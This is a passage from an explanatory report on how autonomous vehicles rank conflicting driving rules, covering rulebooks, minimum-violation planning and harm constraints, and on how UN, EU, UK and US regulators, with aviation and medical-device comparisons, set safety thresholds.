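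Chang and colleagues prove that a car that starts a five-step window at a safe distance will also end it at a safe distance if it keeps to the budget and the cap. The proof assumes that a suitable command exists at every step. In the successful budgeted runs, the computer found no such command in about 16 percent of steps.

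## Conflicts between rules while the system is driving

Two rules can also conflict while a car is driving. If a lorry has broken down in a narrow street, the car may have to cross a solid line to get past. A police officer may wave it through a red light. The car may need to stop because its software can't interpret the scene ahead, while an ambulance is waiting behind. In the worst case, the car can protect its passengers from a crash only by swerving towards somebody on the pavement.

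*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes two real conflicts. When a scooter rider fell out of a bike lane in front of a Waymo car, the car swerved into the next lane and nearly entered oncoming traffic. Few people would dispute that the rider's safety mattered more than keeping to the lane. In the other case, a Tesla crossed into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which is much harder to defend because it put comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. To rule out choices like the Tesla's, somebody has to decide beforehand which rules take priority and write that order in a form that software can apply.

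### How a rulebook compares manoeuvres

A rulebook is a set of driving rules with a stated order of priority. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a driverless-car company, introduced the idea in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019).

Each rule gives every possible manoeuvre a violation score. Zero means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse breach. If a speed rule scored only 0 for compliance and 1 for a breach, a car that was already speeding couldn't lower its score by slowing down. One alternative that Censi and colleagues suggest is to multiply the time above the limit by the largest excess. With a 45 km/h limit, four seconds at up to 50 km/h scores 20 (4 × 5), and two seconds at up to 60 km/h scores 30 (2 × 15). For collisions with people, they suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to the victims' bodies, so that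 braking lowers the score even when the car can't avoid hitting someone.

The next step is to rank the rules. One rule can rank above another, two can rank equally, or the rulebook can leave a pair unranked. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), for example, ranks avoiding a collision above using turn signals correctly, but does not rank the safety of property against the safety of animals.

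The car can then compare two manoeuvres, *x* and *y*. Manoeuvre *x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule on which *x* does worse, there is a higher-ranking rule on which *x* does better. In symbols, where r(x) is the score of *x* on rule *r*:

for every r with r(x) > r(y), there is some r′ ranked above r with r′(x) < r′(y)

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), one of the newest papers on the subject, uses the same test.

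Censi and colleagues give the example of a car that finds an obstacle in its lane and has four possible paths. The lengths in the table are illustrative.

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Passes too close | Crosses the lane line | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stay behind the obstacle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 m |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50 m |
| c: cross the line and pass | 0 | 0 | 1 | 52 m |
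| d: cross the line and swing wide | 0 | 0 | 1 | 55 m |

Not getting blocked ranks highest and keeping the path short ranks lowest. Clearance and lane keeping rank in between and are not ranked against each other. Path b is longer than a, but it is better because it gets past the obstacle, which ranks above length. Paths c and d are better than a for a similar reason. Paths c and d differ only in length, so c is better because it is shorter.

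The test does not rank b against c. Path b is worse on clearance, c is worse on lane keeping, and neither does better on a higher rule. This differs from a tie, because if b were tied with both c and d, then c and d would be tied with each other, but c is better than d.

The car still has to take one of the paths, so someone has to finish the ranking. The order from best to worst is b, c, d, a if lane keeping ranks above clearance, and c, d, b, a if clearance ranks higher. Censi and colleagues hoped that national regulations, based on public debate, would set the main priorities and that developers would settle the rest. A regulator who leaves two rules unranked therefore lets the developer choose between them, and that choice could matter a great deal to a cyclist beside the car when it squeezes past.

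Giving two rules equal rank doesn't settle the conflict either, because each path can still be better on one of them. But it does allow the developer to merge the two into one rule by adding their scores with positive weights, and the system can then compare the paths by their combined scores.

### A police officer at a red light

When a police officer waves a car through a red light, designers can handle the conflict by ranking obeying the police above obeying traffic lights, or by writing an exception into the red-light rule. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes how Manas and Paschke built traffic rules with layers of exceptions. Their base rule forbids crossing a solid line, and an exception allows it if the car is cautiously passing a stalled vehicle.

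Ranking the rules and writing an exception both send the car through the red light. Under a ranking, the car breaks the red-light rule to follow a more important one, so the crossing counts towards a city's limit on running red lights. If the rule has an exception for the case, the crossing isn't a violation and doesn't count. Exceptions suit cases that a lawmaker can list in advance, but a ranking also covers cases that nobody listed.

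In either case, avoiding collisions has to rank above the officer's signal, because the officer may not have seen a child running into the road. The car also has to recognise the officer. If it is only 80 percent sure that the person waving is a police officer, a ranking of rules that assumes the facts are known is not enough to decide whether to go.

### When a tiny breach decides

If every rule ranks above or below every other, the car applies them in strict priority, called lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way. It compares two manoeuvres on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. Designers don't have to choose weights, and no gain in comfort can justify a collision.

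When rules are strictly ranked, a lower rule matters only if the options tie on every rule above it. Exact ties are rare when scores come from continuous measurements, so the lower rules hardly ever matter. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two manoeuvres with scores of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2) on two rules. The first manoeuvre is chosen because its score on the first rule is 0.001 lower, although its breach of the second rule is 50 times as large. Similarly, a car that ranked lane keeping above clearance would pass a cyclist with 20 centimetres to spare rather than put a tyre one centimetre over the line.

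Strict priority can also put the wrong rule first. In another of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car can't stop in time and must either hit an obstacle in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car hits the obstacle. That seems right here, since a head-on crash would probably be worse. But the same ranking would make the car accept a severe crash caused by someone else to avoid a scrape that was its own fault.

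### Tolerances and groups

One fix is to ignore small differences. Halder and colleagues sort each rule's violations into bands and compare only the bands. Exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 km/h or 1 km/h might fall in the same band, and exceeding it by 10 km/h in a higher one. If 3.005 and 3.006 are in the same band, the two manoeuvres tie on the first rule, and the second manoeuvre is chosen because it does better on the second rule.

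Banding still leaves a sharp cutoff at the edge of each band. If one band ended at 3.005, the first manoeuvre would win again. Narrower bands make this more likely. In a simplified test with eight rules and 10,000 random cases, Halder and colleagues found that narrower bands brought the results closer to exact strict priority. This is useful if strict priority is the goal, but it also brings back the excessive sensitivity the bands were meant to remove. Choosing a band's width requires a judgement about which differences matter, and an experiment like this can't determine which ones do.

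Another fix is to rank groups of rules instead of single rules. The method in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) first searches for a path that satisfies every group. If there is none, it relaxes the lowest-ranked group, then the next lowest, while keeping violations as small as possible. For example, when a pedestrian steps into the lane, the car may drop below the minimum speed or change lanes, but it still follows the rule against collisions.

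Xiao and colleagues also use their method to judge a drive afterwards. The drive fails if the computer can find another path that breaks the rules less. This gives investigators a clear but severe test, because the computer searches with a record of how everyone else moved, which the car could only predict during the drive.

Grouping the rules makes a rulebook much easier to discuss. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues collected 19 rules, which have more than 10³⁵ possible orders. They sorted these rules into seven groups, including safety-critical rules, road compliance, progress and comfort. Seven groups have only 5,040 strict orders. A city could also change the order to suit the situation. It might rank progress above road compliance for an ambulance on duty, or give more priority to keeping distance for a car with weak brakes.

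### One number inside the machine

Standard optimisation software looks for the lowest value of a single number. Halder and colleagues show how to turn a strict order into such a number once each rule has a limited set of bands. In their example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. The top rule, avoiding collisions, has a score of 0 or 1. Making progress scores from 0 to 6, and staying in the lane from 0 to 3. The combined score is

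s = 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane

| Path | Collision | Progress | Lane | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The weights preserve the order because the lower scores have a maximum. The worst path without a collision scores 4 × 6 + 3 = 27, which is less than 32, so no loss of progress or lane discipline can outweigh a collision. Without bands, the scores are continuous, and a single number generally cannot represent strict priority among them.

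The system therefore ends up using a weighted score, which its designers had set out to avoid. Koopman's objection to offsets applies only in part, because the weights prevent offsets between rules of different rank. Offsets within a rule are still possible. If the top rule adds up harm to everyone, less harm to one person can offset more harm to another.

The bands can also discard information that matters. With only two levels for collisions, a light bump and a fatal crash get the same score. If the car couldn't avoid a crash, the formula would rank the two by progress. Halder and colleagues also used two levels for collisions in their larger tests, though they note that other choices are possible. Dividing Censi and colleagues' measure of kinetic energy into several bands would avoid the problem.

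### Planning when no path obeys every rule

Minimum-violation planning is the search for the path that breaks the rules least. In Halder and colleagues' design, the car first looks for a path that obeys every rule. If it finds none, it tries to repair a path that breaks a rule. If that also fails, it uses minimum-violation planning. A human operator or an automatic check should approve the resulting path before the car takes it. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

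Halder and colleagues tested the search in simulation with 12 rules. Making way for an ambulance ranked third, below the car's physical limits and avoiding collisions but above staying in the lane and obeying the speed limit. In one scenario, the car was waiting to turn left at a busy junction when an ambulance came up behind it. The car moved aside, returned to its lane after the ambulance had passed, and later braked hard when an impatient driver cut in front.

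They also compared the combined score with the usual method for strict priority, which optimises one rule at a time and holds the earlier results fixed. The usual method found no acceptable path in 51.3 percent of 1,750 scenarios. In the rest, the two methods found almost equally good paths, but the usual one took 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 0.38 for the combined score. Even 0.38 seconds is too slow for a car that needs a new plan at every 0.2-second step of the simulation. The results show that the combined score is a practical way to compute a strict order, but not that the order is good, because the planner's success was measured by its own rules.

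In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues at Torc Robotics (2026) gave up strict priority between rules to make planning faster. Their planner sorts rules into four tiers and gives each a weight: 100 million for safety, 100,000 for traffic regulations, 100 for comfort and 1 for efficiency. It squares the size of each tier's worst breach and multiplies the result by the tier's weight.

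These weights do let a gain on one rule offset a breach of another. The planner penalises coming within 3 metres of other road users, measured from centre to centre. A breach of about 5 millimetres carries roughly the same penalty as exceeding the speed limit by 1 metre per second. A trade of that size is sensible, but strict priority would forbid it. However, breaches have no maximum size, so a large enough gain on a lower tier could outweigh a serious breach of safety. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that the weights favour the higher tiers without guaranteeing their priority.

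The test ran the planner on 150 recorded traffic scenes from Waymo, most of them complicated, in a simulator where the other vehicles react. The comparison included a replay of the human driver's actions and two simpler planners. One steers towards a point ahead and adjusts its speed to the vehicle in front, and the other simulates 15 candidate paths and takes the one with the best score. The measure was the average share of time without a violation across 16 safety and traffic rules.

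| Driver | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Human replay | 93.7% |
| Planner with four tiers | 93.6% |
| Steering and following planner | 91.8% |
| Planner with 15 candidate paths | 91.5% |

When Hajieghrary and colleagues gave all the tiers the same weight, the gap between their planner and the human grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. Raising all the weights to the highest level widened it slightly further, to 1.03 points. The order of the tiers therefore seems to matter more than how heavily the planner penalises breaches overall.

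The planner nearly ties the human driver on average, but it does worse on some measures. The human stayed on drivable surfaces 99.98 percent of the time, compared with 97.12 percent for the planner. The planner also broke the speed limit more often. It made up for this in the average mainly by keeping better distances from other vehicles, though that advantage may be partly artificial because a replayed human can't react to the simulated traffic. The planner would fail a pass-all rule that required it to match the human on every measure.

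Two further rules measured how closely the car followed the human's path, so a car that safely chose a different lane would have lost points. Including these rules changed whether the planner or the human did better in more scenes. With them, the planner did worse than the human in 44 scenes and better in 32. Without them, it did worse in 30 and better in 34.

The planner makes a new plan ten times a second, so it has 100 milliseconds for each. It usually needed 28 milliseconds, but the hardest case took 5.74 seconds. Setting a limit of 90 milliseconds reduced the longest time to 104 milliseconds. When the limit is reached, the computer uses the best plan it has found so far. The planner also records how far it relaxed each rule at every step, so an investigator can see which rules it relaxed before a crash. These results come from simulations in which the planner had perfect knowledge of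 its surroundings, which no real car has.

### What people prefer

Engineers can also check a rulebook against human judgement. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) assembled 92 traffic scenarios with several ways of driving through each, and asked people which of two drives they preferred. They then compared models that learned from the answers with a rulebook they had written without looking at those answers.

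Chang, Beyazit and colleagues later tested their own rulebook on the same data. The table shows how often each method picked the drive that people preferred.

| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Original rulebook combined with a decision tree | 78.4% |
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | 79.1% |
| Chang and Beyazit's rulebook | 80.9% |
| The same rulebook with tuned thresholds | 81.8% |
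| Random forest, a more complex learned model | 82.3% |
| Chang and Beyazit's rulebook, reordered for each scenario | 85.1–86.0% |

The first five results are so close that the differences may mean little. A typical annotator agreed with the group's overall preference only about 84 percent of the time, so a fixed set of rules comes fairly close to the agreement one can expect from a person. Engineers can also see which rule in a rulebook decided each case, which is much harder with a random forest.

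The last row suggests that people change their priorities with the situation, but part of the gain is probably overfitting, because the order used for each scenario was the one that best matched the answers. In one case that is easier to interpret, several pedestrians came close to the car. The rulebook ranked swerving away to gain clearance above holding course, but most people wanted the car to hold its course. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues think this is because the pedestrians had caused the lack of space, and people judge a car less harshly for a breach that somebody else caused.

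Small changes in wording also mattered. Judging whether a car was on the correct side of the road by its centre instead of its whole body changed 69 preferences and lowered agreement by two percentage points. Two cities could therefore adopt the same rules in the same order and still get different driving if they worded the rules differently.

Agreement with a crowd's judgement is good evidence that other road users will find a car's behaviour normal, but weaker evidence that the behaviour is right. People may prefer a smooth drive that passes too close to a cyclist, especially if they have never cycled in traffic.

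### No new victims

Crowds are least helpful when every option will hurt somebody. For these cases, Koopman and Widen propose a simple limit. Once the software judges that the car is reasonably likely to harm someone, it may try to avoid or reduce that harm, but it may not harm anyone who was not already in danger. If *x*₀ is the car's existing plan and H(x) is the set of people whom manoeuvre *x* is likely to harm, the car may choose *x* only if

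H(x) ⊆ H(x₀)

which means that everyone in the first set is also in the second. A car about to hit a tree could brake, or swerve onto empty grass. It could not swerve into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers from severe injury.

Koopman and Widen accept that this rule may not minimise total harm. They defend it as workable until people agree on a better one, and they expect such dilemmas to account for a small fraction of crashes. The rule also doesn't require engineers to decide how much each person's life counts, so it is much easier to program than a ranking of victims.

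Taken literally, though, the limit also protects passengers at a pedestrian's expense. Suppose the car is about to hit a pedestrian and could swerve into a wall instead, injuring its passenger. The passenger was not in danger under the existing plan, so the limit forbids the swerve. The German ethics commission's narrower principle protects people who don't directly benefit from the automation. A limit based on that principle would protect the pedestrian in both cases and allow the car to swerve into the wall.

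Braking can raise the same problem. If a child runs into the road and a motorcyclist is following closely, braking hard may injure the motorcyclist, who was not in danger before. Few people would want the car to keep going. An exception for braking would cover this case, and drivers already know they must leave room to stop.

The limit also depends on the probability at which the software counts harm as likely. If the threshold is 10 percent, the car may take a 9 percent chance of hitting a bystander to save a passenger, but not an 11 percent chance. A car that makes ten plans a second also needs a rule for which one counts as the existing plan. If each new plan became the existing plan, the car could drift towards a bystander in small steps that each added only a little risk. It is more sensible to use the plan the car had when it first detected the danger.

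### When stopping isn't safe

Many designs respond to any problem by stopping the car, which seems to avoid these dilemmas. Hajieghrary and colleagues' planner, for example, brakes gently when it fails to find a plan, which happened in 0.58 percent of attempts without the time limit. A stationary car breaks few driving rules because most of them concern what a moving car might do wrong. Hajieghrary and colleagues warn that a planner could look safe merely by making no progress, and they recommend also scoring progress along the route.

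The danger of stopping depends on where the car is and how long it stays there. Koopman and Widen want makers to count the harm that can follow a stop in a traffic lane, such as a collision with another vehicle or a train, or a delay to emergency crews. Suppose that creeping to the kerb with poor visibility has a 1 in 100,000 chance of injuring someone, while standing in the lane has a 1 in 500,000 chance per minute. The car should then move only if help will take more than five minutes to arrive. That limit would be shorter if an ambulance were waiting behind the car.

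A rulebook with strict priorities handles such conflicts badly. If it ranks staying put when unsure above making way for an ambulance, the car will block the ambulance at the slightest doubt. With the opposite ranking, the car might drive over a fire hose or towards a firefighter it had failed to recognise. Setting a tolerance for doubt works better. The car could creep aside at walking pace as long as its doubt stayed below a set level, and call a remote operator if it didn't. The maker's choice of level would matter a great deal to San Francisco's fire department.

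Sometimes the safest choice is to act earlier and avoid the conflict. Koopman and Widen give an example, based on a 2022 California crash report, of a robotaxi that turned left across a wide road at night while a speeding car approached in a turn-only lane. The robotaxi's software predicted that the other car would slow down and turn. When it didn't, the robotaxi made an emergency stop in the other car's path, and several people were hurt in the crash. By the time the robotaxi stopped, all its options may have been bad, but it could have waited a few seconds before turning. Halder's and Hajieghrary's planners look only three seconds ahead, which may be too short to detect that a turn could leave the car stranded in front of oncoming traffic.

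## Who sets the thresholds: rules for cars, aircraft and medical software

A carmaker that programs its cars to look only three seconds ahead, or to creep aside for an ambulance only when their uncertainty is below a set level, sets a threshold for everyone on the street. The law determines how much freedom it has to do this. European and UN rules compare the car with a human driver and leave most of the numbers to the maker. American regulators mostly act against specific defects after they appear. The rules for aircraft and medical software rely more on limits fixed before release.

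### No more risk than a careful driver

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane while the person at the wheel does something else. EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles that work in a set area, on a set route or in a car park. Both require vehicles to be free of unreasonable risk. Nolte and colleagues point out that both texts define unreasonable risk but not risk itself. In Regulation 157, the overall risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle".

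The EU definition is looser. The original text of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) compares the risk with that of "a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations, which could mean one with an average driver. It later lists careful driving among the things a manufacturer must consider when setting its acceptance criteria. A footnote suggests a criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, but the manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is still reasonable.

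Because the suggested limit is per hour, the number of deaths it allows per mile depends on speed. It would allow a shuttle that averaged 10 miles per hour one death per 100 million miles, close to the US rate of 1.10 for human drivers. A car that averaged 25 miles per hour would be allowed only 0.4 deaths over the same distance. By the rule of three, it would take 30 million hours without a death to show that a vehicle meets the limit. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving 12 hours a day, would need more than four and a half years to drive that many hours. According to Europalov, 1,500 is the most vehicles of one type that can be registered in the EU each year under the small-series scheme. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the Commission lifted this cap for automated parking in March 2026. Because it would take so long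 to drive enough hours, an approval authority has to rely mainly on the maker's documents, backed by spot checks and tests.

Other parts of the EU regulation work as safety constraints. The software may not weigh lives by personal characteristics or put protecting the vehicle's occupants ahead of protecting people outside it. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

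One of these constraints divides risk between groups. When another road user cuts in, the vehicle must avoid a collision if the time remaining before impact is at least

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here *v* is the difference in speed, β is the vehicle's deceleration, ρ is the delay before it starts to brake and τ is the time it takes to reach full braking. For most vehicles, β is 6 metres per second squared. Braking that hard could throw standing passengers to the floor, so for a vehicle carrying them β is only 2.4 when another vehicle cuts in. At a speed difference of 60 km/h, such a vehicle has to avoid the crash only if it has at least 3.63 seconds to do so, compared with 1.64 for an ordinary car. If a pedestrian or cyclist is in the way, β is 6 even with standing passengers. The rule therefore lets passengers' comfort and balance limit braking when the people the vehicle might hit are in another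 vehicle, which gives them some protection, but not when they are on foot or on a bicycle.

German national law shows the trouble unclear limits can cause. Nolte and colleagues found that one passage allows an operating area if the vehicle doesn't endanger people significantly more than local traffic usually does. Another requires evidence that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. A third requires the authorities to withdraw a permit if they cannot rule out a danger to life, which taken literally would ban every vehicle on the road.

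### A global regulation that leaves the method open

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems that do all the driving. The forum added the same rules to two treaties, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries in the 1958 treaty accept one another's approvals, so a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 treaty, which does not provide for this. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the version under the 1998 treaty as a template that each country can choose to adopt. The forum's officials expect the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

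The standard is again a competent and careful human driver. The maker must have an audited system for managing safety, write a safety case for the authority to review, and monitor its cars after release. Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, makers would be asked to explain how they define and apply the standard. They could use data on human drivers, a list of expected behaviours or both, with no one approach presumed to be better.

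The standard allows this flexibility because nobody can calculate a crash rate for careful drivers alone. But two makers could interpret it very differently. Suppose average drivers have four crashes per million miles and careful ones have two. A car with three would be safer than the average driver but still fail, unless its maker's sample of "careful" drivers included some who weren't careful.

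Mutual recognition makes this more important, because a lenient authority in one country can approve a car for many others. Richard Damm, who chairs the working party behind the rules, told reporters that they were "not a compromise on safety". The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* as the beginning of a framework, but warned against treating them as final validation of the technology.

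### Britain's ten principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts the Secretary of State for Transport in charge of the safety standard. Section 2 of the Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the minister to write principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and making British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The minister must consult groups representing businesses, road users and road safety, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the principles.

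*Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation published that June, proposes ten principles for how a vehicle should behave, including obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and interacting safely with emergency services. It rejects a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to show whether a car meets such a target, crash rates vary by type of road, and some police forces' records are unreliable. The minister would also have to decide before the crash rate was known.

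The government argues that a vehicle that behaves like a careful and competent driver will also make the roads safer, because the average driver is sometimes drunk, tired or distracted. This is plausible but not guaranteed, since a car could signal, yield and keep its distance perfectly in an hour-long test and still have a rare fault that kills people. The annual monitoring required by the Act could eventually reveal such a fault.

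When an earlier government proposed the standard, 56 percent of respondents were in favour and 39 percent against. Some wanted machines held to a higher standard, and others doubted that the cars could meet this one. In six public workshops, people found the phrase somewhat ambiguous but accepted it more readily once they learned that it meant better than average. The Dutch vehicle authority has a more concrete version for lane-keeping systems, which is a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

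Under the sixth principle, which covers risk transfer, a vehicle should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The government also states that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group, which is stricter. If "disproportionate" means out of proportion to the benefit, the minister could accept a small rise in cyclists' deaths in return for a large fall in drivers' deaths, an offset that Koopman wants to rule out. The final text should specify whether "disproportionate" has this meaning.

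The minister must have "particular regard" to the principles but may also weigh them against one another, so a vehicle need not satisfy every one. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warned the government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers could hide important differences. The ten principles would reveal some of them, but the minister would decide how much those differences matter. The consultation closed in September 2026, and according to BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, the statement will go to Parliament in 2027.

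### Recalls and competency tests in the United States

In the United States, no authority approves a car before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) describes these standards as designed mainly around human-driven vehicles. NHTSA can investigate vehicles in service and order a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk.

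A good crash record doesn't protect a maker from a recall. Waymo recalled thousands of cars and suspended its freeway service in 2026 after some of them drove through construction zones at speed, according to TTNews' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026). American law therefore enforces something close to Koopman's constraint on specific defects, but it doesn't require a positive risk balance. His imaginary fleet that drives like an average 18-year-old might never face a recall.

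NHTSA wants to add tests that a car must pass. On 30 July 2026, in *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, it announced that it had begun work on national competency standards. A three-year, $5 million consortium with an industry standards body will gather data for the standards. The tests must be objective so that a maker can "know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes, in the words of NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison. Makers certify their own cars under the American system, so objectivity matters more there than under the UN rules.

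A competency test could require a car to stop for a school bus in every one of a set number of trials, in different light and weather. A set of such tests would amount to a pass-all rule. But makers would know the tests in advance and could tune their cars to them, and cars would still meet situations on the road that no test includes. A safety case can cover more of those situations, but someone has to judge whether its arguments are good enough. NHTSA also plans to choose measurements that predict and track the real safety outcomes of each competency, which could show when a test had stopped being useful.

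The standards are at an early stage, but Morrison hopes to finish them before the presidential term ends in January 2029. The law firm Sidley is less confident, noting in *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) that the agency had not yet even proposed a rule. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety insisted that the consortium should not replace binding federal rules, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

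Congress has a more specific proposal for emergency crews, whose complaints had led to NHTSA's warning letter of 8 July. Kevin Mullin, a California congressman, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act later that month. Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, describes its main requirements:

- Companies must run an emergency hotline at all hours and respond within 30 seconds.
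- Emergency services can have an area closed to driverless cars for up to 72 hours, and companies must comply within two minutes.
- Companies must give every emergency service in their area a guide to handling their vehicles.
- NHTSA must set minimum performance standards for the cars within two years.

Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties. The first two requirements are easy to check because they have numbers, but they measure the company's response, not how long a fire engine is delayed. A company could answer every call in ten seconds and still leave a car in front of a fire station for half an hour. Only the later NHTSA standards could limit that delay. The bill still has to pass, and if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

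### Aircraft: improbable and not from a single failure

American and European rules for large aeroplanes set both a numerical limit and a design requirement for catastrophic system failures, which are those that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill people. Such a failure must be extremely improbable, which regulators interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour, and no single fault may cause it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) long applied the single-fault condition through its guidance and wrote it into its general rule on aircraft systems in 2024, as European regulators had already done.

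Regulators derived the number from accident records. When they developed the rule, large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators therefore limited new designs to a total of one such accident per 10 million flight hours from system failures. They assumed that an aircraft might have 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the total equally, which allowed each failure once per billion flight hours. Regulators could set scenario limits for driverless cars in the same way.

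No maker can prove such a small probability by flying. By the rule of three, that would take three billion flight hours without the failure, or 200 years for a fleet of 5,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. Engineers therefore calculate the probability from the failure rates of the parts, and the calculation can be wrong.

Suppose two pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft crashes only if both fail in the same hour. If they fail independently, the probability is

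10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

which is ten times better than the limit. But if one failure in a thousand comes from a cause that disables both pumps, such as contaminated fluid, the probability is about 10⁻⁸, ten times worse than the limit. Regulators count a set of failures as a single failure if the maker can't show that they are independent, so the second condition forces engineers to look for shared causes.

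The second condition also protects against a badly wrong estimate for one part, so it is worth keeping even when the calculated probability of failure is tiny. Engineers might calculate that a valve fails once in 10 billion hours, when a manufacturing fault makes one batch fail once in 100 hours. If the valve has no backup, the first failure could destroy the aircraft. With an independent backup that fails once in 100,000 hours, both would fail together about once in 10 million hours. That is still more often than the limit allows, but mechanics would probably find the broken valves long before then.

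The two aircraft conditions protect the same people from the same harm in different ways, whereas most of Koopman's constraints protect different people or limit different harms. Both approaches require a system to meet every condition, but the aircraft requirement can be justified without deciding whether one person's gain can offset another's loss. Someone who cared only about total deaths could accept it as a safeguard against bad evidence.

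The ban on catastrophic single failures still depends on who classifies the failures. The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down after a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing rated an unwanted activation as less than catastrophic, partly because it optimistically assumed that pilots would counter it within a few seconds, so the ban didn't apply. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA didn't challenge the assumption. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

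### Two limits for an eye-screening program

IDx-DR is a program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. It gives a result without a doctor looking at the images. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested it in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018).

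The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites in the United States. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after four hours of training. An independent reading centre used more detailed images of the same people's eyes to decide who had more than mild retinopathy. The program had to meet separate minimums for sensitivity, the share of people with this level of disease it flagged, and specificity, the share of the others it cleared.

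| Measure | Limit | Result | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The trial recruited extra people at high risk, and these results adjust for that. Among the 819 participants with complete results, the program flagged 173 of the 198 who were ill and cleared 556 of the 621 who weren't.

A single minimum for accuracy would have given much weaker protection. A program that flagged only half of the ill participants and cleared 95 percent of the others would have been right 84 percent of the time. It could have met a minimum of 80 percent while missing 99 people with disease.

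The sensitivity result is less certain than the specificity result. The lower end of its interval is 81.8 percent, so the trial didn't show with 95 percent confidence that the true figure is above 85. Showing that at the same observed rate would have taken roughly 620 ill participants instead of 198. The trial also had to account for images the program couldn't use. The program produced a result for 96.1 percent of the people whose eyes the reading centre could grade. Without that figure, a maker could improve both scores by having its program return no result for difficult cases, much as a driverless car can avoid crashes by stopping whenever its software has low confidence.

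The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in April 2018. It still requires makers of later programs of the same type to report sensitivity and specificity separately, but it sets no minimum for either. A competitor, EyeArt, reached a sensitivity of about 96 percent and a specificity of about 85 percent in a trial that Ipp and colleagues published in 2021. Among 1,000 patients of whom 200 were ill, those rates would mean about 8 missed cases and 120 false alarms, compared with about 26 and 74 for IDx-DR. The trials had different participants, so this isn't a fair comparison of the programs. Both would meet the thresholds set for IDx-DR, and a clinic would still have to decide whether 18 fewer missed cases are worth 46 more false alarms.

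The rules for updates have changed more. The trial tested a fixed version of IDx-DR, and a significant change would have needed a new review. Makers can now ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, including the tests that each new version must pass. If a change stays within the plan and passes, the maker can release it without applying again. Regulators could use a similar system for driverless cars, in which they approve the limits once and the maker publishes each new version's results.

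### Who counts, and who can say no

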